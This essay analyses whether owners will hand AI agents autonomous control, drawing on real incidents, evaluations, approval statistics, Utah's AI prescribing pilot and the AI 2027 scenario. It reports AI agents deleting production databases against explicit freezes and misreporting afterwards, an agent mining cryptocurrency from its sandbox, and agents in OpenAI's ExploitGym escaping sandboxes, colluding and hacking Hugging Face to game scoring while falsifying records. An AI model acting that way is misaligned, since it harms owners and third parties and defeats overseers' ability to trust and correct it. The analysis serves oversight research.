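In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze that barred the agent from changing anything, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent had reportedly made up test results and data.

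The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and got the data back. Asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked, though a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI probably wouldn't have prevented the incident, but that he would have challenged the claim about the lost data. An owner who reviews an agent's work afterwards has to check the work itself, because the agent's report may be wrong.

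Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

Nine months later, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, did much the same to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. During a routine task in a test environment, it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting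 provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, gives the company's account. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens with narrow access, but this one had the widest access possible, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process made it easy to end up with such a token. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately.

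Early reports described a serious loss, and TechRepublic reported that PocketOS had restored its database from a three-month-old backup. Later that week, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had recovered the deleted data. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back and the backups had only appeared to be gone. If so, PocketOS and its customers lost 30 hours of service and a good deal of work, but they did not permanently lose any records.

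Lemkin and PocketOS had both tried to limit an agent with written instructions while its credentials allowed far more. An instruction to ask first doesn't enforce prior approval, because the agent can still act without asking. Both agents had autonomous control, although their owners thought they had withheld it. Owners who believe they are being cautious may often make the same mistake.

Railway's fix was to delay every deletion by 48 hours, whether a person or a program requests it. The agent is no less likely to make the same mistake, but the mistake would do much less damage.

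Abdelwahab also argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. But people don't always stop either. Knight Capital's staff spread a fault in their trading software to seven more servers while trying to fix it. We also can't tell from two well-publicised accidents how often agents delete databases, because nobody has counted the agents that did similar work without trouble.

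### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The database agents were at least trying to do their jobs. A stranger case involves an agent model called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to stop its actions from affecting anything else.

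Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred, and when they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

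The agent had used some of the chips assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. Another time, it opened a type of connection to an outside computer that can let someone in past the firewall. Nobody had asked for either, and the tasks didn't require them. The researchers say the mining diverted compute from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal and reputational risk. They didn't quantify the loss, so it may have been small.

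The researchers call these actions side effects of training an agent to use tools. That fits the timing but doesn't explain why a model would start mining cryptocurrency, and it is unclear from their account whether anyone would have received the coins. Their training curves looked normal, and the first warning came from a company-wide network firewall. The researchers responded by building training examples in which the agent encounters a security trap and avoids it.

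### The July 2026 break-in

The most serious incident so far took place at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes without internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it puts on its public products in order to measure what the models were capable of, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

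Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways out of their isolation and began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

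The agents already had the hidden answers because they had worked out how the test generated them. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check how an agent got its answer, so the attack gained them nothing on the test.

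Over several days, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

#### Why nobody stopped it

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The managers handling the outage didn't know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Within days, the agents had set up a new board.

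OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 19, a security alert about unusual credentials led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the intrusion to its agents the next day.

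OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It was running on many training runs and on most of the coding agents that staff used, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because the company improved the software after studying the incident. It also found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure on ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack infrastructure, and more informative about AI companies' own clusters, where staff run unreleased models with fewer restrictions.

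#### What pooled agents can do

Limits on individual agents did little once the agents could work together. They divided up the work and shared discoveries, and some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved as much. A company that gives each of 1,000 agents a modest budget may therefore also need a limit on their combined spending.

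The behaviour also spread, much as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing soon joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but carried on. One agent paused to consider whether it had permission, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

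After-the-fact review depends on accurate records, but at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified parts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scoring program rather than people, but a person reading the same record would also have been misled.

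OpenAI deactivated the internal model most responsible, an unreleased research prototype, and blocked its researchers from using it. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release and moved staff to security work. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI owned the computers and could let agents use them without anyone's permission, but a mistake there still reached another firm's servers and delayed OpenAI's own research.

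### Agents that choose experiments well

TasteVal measures how well AI models use computing power for research. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote its eight tasks, which include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The AI model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The tested model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

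Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They paid each expert to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same budgets and coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as that standard, which roughly means it could match in 17 hours what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead looks real but its size is uncertain. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

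On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are improving faster at reaching a good result early than at reaching a much better one.

The tasks are easier than real research in one important way, because each comes with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks and described the goal only loosely, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts might also have done worse on the vaguer versions, which they never tried. But much of the research at an AI company resembles the vaguer versions more closely.

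Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts measured early how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. On a big cluster, this could waste a lot of compute on pursuing gains that are only noise.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the human experts' submissions. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods, so the test can't show whether AI would fall behind on problems that need new ideas.

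Cheating was rare. An AI auditor, whose findings the researchers checked by hand, flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn credit careful design of the prompts and the test environment. The tasks probably helped too, because an agent could always improve its score honestly, while many ExploitGym agents had no honest way to succeed.

No person approved the experiments in advance, but the agents had a fixed budget, and an AI monitor read each proposed experiment before the coding agent saw it. In a separate trial, Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 write and run its own code directly on the chip. It did about as well as it had with a separate coder, at roughly half the cost, but in one of 48 runs the scored submission broke the task's rules. A company could easily accept that rate for $100 of chip time, but it would be far too high for a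 $72 million training run.

### What AI companies allow on their own clusters

Agents already do much of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, an estimate METR has since called too low. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from agents the companies use internally.

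Companies check this work in several ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers informal monitoring, "offline" monitoring of records after an agent has acted, review of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. Code review can stop a bad change before it takes effect, whereas offline monitoring can only discover it later.

The checks had gaps. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI, and its automated offline monitoring didn't cover it. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and jobs on the cluster were deleted. As at PocketOS, an agent got this freedom through a leftover setting, without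 anyone at the company deciding to grant it.

Since July, OpenAI has required software to monitor the reasoning of all tool-using agents in training and testing whose models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra models, the rule also covers all other use with tools. A severe alert pages the staff on duty, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases automatically.

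A 30-minute limit suits an attack that builds up over days, like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Fast, irreversible actions need a block or a delay that takes effect before anyone reads an alert, such as Railway's 48-hour wait.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar steps at Anthropic. The company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built software to monitor them. Most have resumed, and some are awaiting human review. Anthropic has also extended offline monitoring to most of its internal agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

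Even after the worst incident of its kind, OpenAI kept agents working on its clusters and added more software to monitor them, without requiring a person to approve each command. The agents have bounded authority, and AI now does most of the after-the-fact review. Monitors built on similar models may share the agents' blind spots, and they depend on agents writing down what they are really doing. Baker and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor can learn to stop mentioning their cheating. Anthropic says it modified its new monitoring software to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

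## Whether owners will withhold control or hand it over

OpenAI let agents keep running commands on its clusters without a person approving each one, even after its agents had broken into another company. But AI companies are unusual owners, because they understand the technology better than anyone and gain the most from using it. The third premise of the objection is that owners in general, including hospitals, manufacturers and ordinary customers, will see how unreliable agents are and refuse to let them act alone.

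### Reasons to hold back

The law forbids some handovers and makes others expensive. Normally only doctors and a few other licensed clinicians may prescribe drugs in the US, and about 40 states have passed laws on how far health providers can use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Elsewhere an owner may be free to use an agent but must pay for its mistakes. A manufacturer whose agent sends money to a thief often can't recover it from the bank, so its finance director has good reason to keep a person involved.

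Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, predict that people will stay in control of advanced AI, mainly because of market pressure, though regulation should help. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect firms to be constantly tempted to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish, but expect the risk of accidents to hold them back.

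One of their own examples counts against this. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Selling and buying it still made business sense, because customers could not see the errors in advance. It only advised doctors, so hospitals may have been less careful with it than they would be with a system that could act alone.

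Narayanan and Kapoor also count audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, narrow permissions and reversible actions as control, and they call human review of every decision an extreme form of oversight. A manufacturer could meet their standard by letting an agent pay known suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice and having a clerk check the payments on Friday. The agent would still have autonomous control, because nobody would approve its payments first. Their prediction that owners will put limits on agents therefore doesn't imply that owners will refuse to let agents act alone.

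### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that the market rewards caution is self-driving cars. They compare four companies as of 2025. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reportedly had a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and was about to close. Uber had sold its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla had also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, but nobody yet knew how much these would hurt it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference in the companies' success.

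Four companies, one of them undecided, are very little evidence for a general rule. Waymo had other advantages. It began as a Google project in 2009, years before Cruise existed, and its rich parent could afford to wait for revenue. Money and time help a company both to be careful and to survive, so careful companies would tend to survive even if passengers didn't care about safety.

The case that poor safety made a company fall behind is strongest for Cruise, but much of the damage came from state action. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented information about them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the loss of the licence a big part of why Cruise fell behind, although they describe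 regulation's role in the industry as small but helpful. If the threat of losing a licence made safety profitable, the lesson applies much better to medicine and aviation than to software that pays invoices, which needs no licence.

The comparison is also a strange argument for keeping people in control, because the winner, Waymo, runs cars with no driver. Waymo tested with safety drivers for years, then removed them. Its success is evidence that caution can be a good way to hand over control, and that the handover can take a long time when mistakes kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. A defender of the objection can fairly cite that delay, but it isn't an example of owners refusing to hand over control.

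### When the careless firm looks better run

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that reviewing every action throws away much of the benefit of automation. They expect such review either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They also acknowledge that races to cut corners on safety were extremely common in industries such as mining, steamboats, meatpacking and clothing manufacturing. Firms could push the costs of accidents onto workers and customers, and the races ended once regulation made the firms pay.

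A firm that uses agents will often bear its own losses, which should make it more careful than a steamboat owner. But it may learn too late that it needed to be careful. The firm described earlier could spend $1 million a year reviewing its payments to guard against a $2 million loss. A rival that skips review saves that money and has a 54% chance of getting through the year without such a loss, so in any single year most firms that skip review would look better run than the careful one. After three years only about 15% of them would still have a clean record, but by then their lower prices might have won over the careful firm's customers. Because frequent mistakes hurt a business sooner than rare disasters usually do, "too error prone to make business sense" is a safer prediction about an agent that botches one invoice in ten than about one that ruins a firm every few years.

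Waiting for human approval also slows agents down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves research agents running overnight and has staff review the finished code in the morning. If a person had to approve each command, the agents would stop when everyone went home. Anthropic also reports that business customers who let software approve the agent's commands complete about 25% more code changes than others. Those customers chose to do so and may be keener users of AI, so some of the gap probably has other causes.

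Individuals often hand over control without waiting for their employer or bank to agree, as bank customers did when they gave agents their passwords. Among programmers using Claude Code, 62% had at some point turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about a certain type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted automated approval because its engineers were so tired of the prompts that they were moving towards bypassing the checks.

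### How approval becomes a habit

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how people respond when an AI agent keeps asking for permission. The company sells the agent, which does more paid work when it spends less time waiting for approval, so the figures deserve a close look.

In the earlier set, the February 2026 study, people with 750 sessions used full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers. Anthropic reads this as trust building up gradually. But the study counted only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five or more a day. People who dislike giving up control may never use an agent that much. Some of the rise may therefore come from cautious users being missing from the groups with more sessions, rather than from individuals changing their habits.

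Anthropic takes experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but users' reasons for interrupting make that less reassuring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the interruptions look like ordinary project management.

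Anthropic's own staff seem to have given the agent more control as its results improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models also supervised harder work less closely. Someone appeared to be involved in 87% of those agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper estimates, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Errors are probably hardest for a person to spot in the complex tasks, which people supervised least.

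The second set of figures, published in August, is stronger evidence against the idea that a person's approval is a safeguard. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests to run a command. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the work plans it submitted for approval. People evidently do read the agent's requests when they get a few large ones instead of hundreds of small ones.

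To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to do a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being assessed, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a routine permission request with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

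The testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate is far below the 80% assumed for the clerk in the earlier examples, so each review prevents only about a sixth as much loss. The fall from 17% to 5% also suggests that an owner can't make the system safer just by requiring more approvals, since each additional request may make people pay less attention to the others.

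Human supervision can fail in the same way when lives are at stake. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver whose job was to take over if the software failed. US crash investigators found that the driver was distracted by a phone.

Anthropic responded by taking people out of routine approvals. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where a separate program approves safe commands and blocks risky ones, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. New users who leave the settings alone now give up the power of approval, which they kept by default until August. Many people never change a default setting, so this probably hands over more control than many individual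 decisions to trust the agent would have.

Programmers' behavior may be a poor guide to how other owners will behave. In its February study, Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and compare before release. It expects the shift to be slower in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic also argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company benefits from that conclusion, but its trial with the testers supports it.

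### Control in stages

Utah is trying a middle course, giving an AI system more freedom as its record grows. The state's AI office can sign an agreement not to enforce certain rules against one company, for one service and a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026 the office set aside the requirement for a licensed prescriber so that an app from Nolla Health, a New York start-up, could prescribe acne treatments.

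Adults with mild to moderate acne photograph their faces and fill in a medical questionnaire. The app scores the acne, weighs the score against the patient's history, and picks one of eight creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills, and it passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The app is given the power to prescribe instead of money, but the levels of control are the same as for a payment agent.

| Patients | What the app may do | What physicians check |
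|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Propose a prescription | Every one, before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Send prescriptions itself | Every one, afterwards, each week |
| After 500 | Send prescriptions itself | At least 10%, once a month |

This schedule comes from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. It says the app can advance only if the reviewers agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and the app never misses a "hard stop", a patient who should not get the drug. The state must also approve each step. In the terms used for payments, the app starts with prior approval and moves to bounded authority after its hundredth patient.

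#### What 500 clean cases would prove

Suppose the app handles its first 500 patients without a serious error. By the rule of three, the state could then be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3 in 500, or one in 167. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm an error does. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If a physician's review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and a typical error costs the patient $200, then review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below one in 16. About 50 cases without an error would be enough to show that with the same confidence.

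Rarer errors could be much worse. The permitted drugs include retinoids, which doctors generally avoid during pregnancy. If a serious error cost $100,000, the same review would be worth doing until the error rate fell below one in 8,000, and showing that it had would take about 24,000 cases without such an error. An app that made one in every 1,000 patients would still have a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without making any.

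The 500 patients also provide less evidence on hard stops than the total suggests, because most patients don't have one. If one applicant in 20 did, the first 500 would include only about 25 of them, and a perfect record on 25 patients would leave a miss rate of up to about 11% plausible. If the 500 were spread evenly over eight drugs, each drug would have about 60 patients, and 60 patients with no errors would rule out only an error rate above roughly 5% for that drug. Utah's earlier pilot, which let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, handled this better. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew drugs in that class unsupervised.

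The 95% agreement rule is looser than it sounds, because an app that disagreed with its reviewers about five of the first 100 patients would pass even though its true rate of disagreement could be around 10%. Not every disagreement is an error, since two dermatologists often choose different creams. But agreement can also make the app look better than it is, because the physicians see its recommendation before they judge it, and after dozens of sensible ones they may drift towards approving everything, as the programmers did. Asking them to choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice would give a much better measure.

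After 500 patients, the monthly sample would find rare errors slowly. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong and reviewers caught every error in a 10% sample, they would find the first one after about 10,000 prescriptions on average. By then, about ten patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner.

Nolla has other evidence. Its chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested the app on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the app agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in internal tests. Testing on that many cases could reveal fairly rare errors, if the cases resembled the patients who now sign up and the company was looking for the errors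 that matter.

#### Who objected, and who pays

The first pilot went ahead without the state's medical licensing board, which found out late and objected. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that without one patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent a day later. The state refused to suspend the pilot but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees its reviews.

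Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, gave the state's reasons as a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Proof that the AI was reliable played little part. The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed cream about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said that AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, and doubted that it could. Doctors, like banks, have income to protect, but the board's point about stale prescriptions is valid whatever its motives.

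Utah's agreement covers only the state's own enforcement of licensing rules and does not protect Nolla or its physicians from lawsuits. The state can remove a company that breaks the terms, and under state law the state owes nothing for any harm, according to FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*. Each prescription also carries the name of a supervising clinician, even though no person wrote it. ApprovalMax's finance chief had argued that an agent shouldn't approve payments because responsibility can't be automated. Utah has automated the prescribing decision while keeping a person responsible for it. We don't know whether clinicians will keep allowing their names to be used after the first lawsuit, and a few expensive judgments could bring back prior approval faster than any licensing board.

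### Tasks, and power over people

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing control to AI, and they sounded as if they disagreed about all of it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at other companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

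Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written on November 22, without naming Anthropic, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who did not name Anthropic either, had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to the full text in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he thinks the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, since people should not trade self-determination for efficiency even if the trade would work. He treats letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program as a separate question, on which his view is mixed. He said his rivals' products differ little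 from Anthropic's on this question, and that some rivals repeat slogans about human control without acting on them.

His critics have some grounds for suspicion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he told the New York Times "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who order people around. The first remark fits his distinction if he meant something like braking a car. The second fits it badly, although he was not necessarily endorsing what he predicted.

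The distinction is still useful. When a manufacturer lets an agent pay its bills, it sets the limits, bears most of the losses and can cancel the agent's access at any time. An AI that set taxes or decided court cases would bind people who had never agreed to it and could not withdraw. The main difference between the two cases is whether the people affected can refuse or reverse the decision. The size of the task and the skill it takes matter much less. An acne patient in Utah can see a dermatologist instead. A shop worker whose manager is an agent can quit, but that is harder, and someone who applies for a loan in a town where every lender uses the same model may have no alternative. Such cases fall in between, and firms could create many of them one task at a time without anyone deciding to hand over society.

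The quarrel was mostly about government, so it gives little evidence about who will control bank accounts and computing clusters. None of the three executives proposed that a person should approve each action an agent takes, and all three companies sell or build systems that do more and more without asking for approval. If anything, Amodei proposed the more specific limits. He said that society might want to slow some uses that would destroy jobs, and that using AI to do AI safety research needs caution because people may be unable to trust the results.

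His remaining example involves the AI companies' own computers. He wrote that using AI too autonomously to build the next generation of AI might make it improve faster than people could control or adjust to, and that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision. He did not say where supervision stops being meaningful. Anthropic reported in its stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next.

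## Whether a fast takeoff needs AI that acts unsupervised

The objection's last premise is that fast takeoff and economic transformation will come later if owners withhold autonomous control from AI. The owners who matter most for takeoff are a handful of AI companies. They have an unusual reason to run agents unsupervised on company computers, because the agents might help them build better agents.

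### How AI could speed up AI research

AI companies improve their models mainly by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. Each accounts for about half of recent progress, according to AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. An AI that is good at research could help find better algorithms, and the improved AI would then be more help in finding the next ones.

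This feedback loop could speed up or slow down. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability makes the work go twice as fast. Each doubling also needs more research than the last, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long. After a first doubling in 12 months, the next would take nine, and the one after that less than seven. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the times grow from 12 months to 18 to 27. Nobody has shown which case is closer to the truth.

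Even a loop that speeds up eventually reaches a limit. AI 2027 gives the example of AIs that do research 100 times as fast as people. If human scientists would have hit physical limits after five to ten years, these AIs would hit them in 18 to 37 days.

### AI 2027, step by step

The scenario follows an invented American company called OpenBrain, whose models are named Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, led the team, which included Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. The team expresses OpenBrain's research speed as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

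In mid-2025, the scenario's personal assistants are unreliable and ask users to confirm purchases. Its coding agents already take instructions over Slack and make large code changes by themselves, because this sometimes saves days of work. So even at the start, people in the scenario trust agents with code more readily than with money.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is using Agent-1 for its own research by early 2026, and its algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Change is slower elsewhere. Late in the year, the US Defense Department starts buying AI services directly from OpenBrain, but its bureaucracy delays their use.

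In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, but only about as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones to run. Each researcher becomes the manager of a team of agents, and the multiplier reaches 3. The safety staff find that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain doesn't release the model to the public but keeps using it for research.

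In the AI 2027 scenario, by March 2027 the leading AI company has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 writing code, managed by its human engineers, and algorithmic progress is four times as fast as it would be without AI. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, and the agents make a week's worth of progress every night.

Agent-4 arrives in September, with 300,000 copies and a multiplier of about 50. People can't follow its work, so Agent-3 monitors it, and evidence grows that Agent-4 is working against its owners. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using it. In one ending they keep using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and a few years later AI takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the other, they return to weaker models that people can monitor.

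People in the story keep giving agents more freedom because it makes research faster and they fear falling behind. Nobody at OpenBrain works out whether the agents' error rate is low enough. By September the company has good evidence that the rate is too high, but in the first ending it goes ahead anyway.

#### How the dates have held up

The AI 2027 team did not think events would probably move this fast. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compares the method to planning a building project. The team imagined the most plausible next step each time, which leaves out wars, tariffs and other surprises that can slow things down more than they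 can speed them up. In the researcher's own most likely story, people lose control around 2028, but the researcher's median for such a story was about 2030 or 2031.

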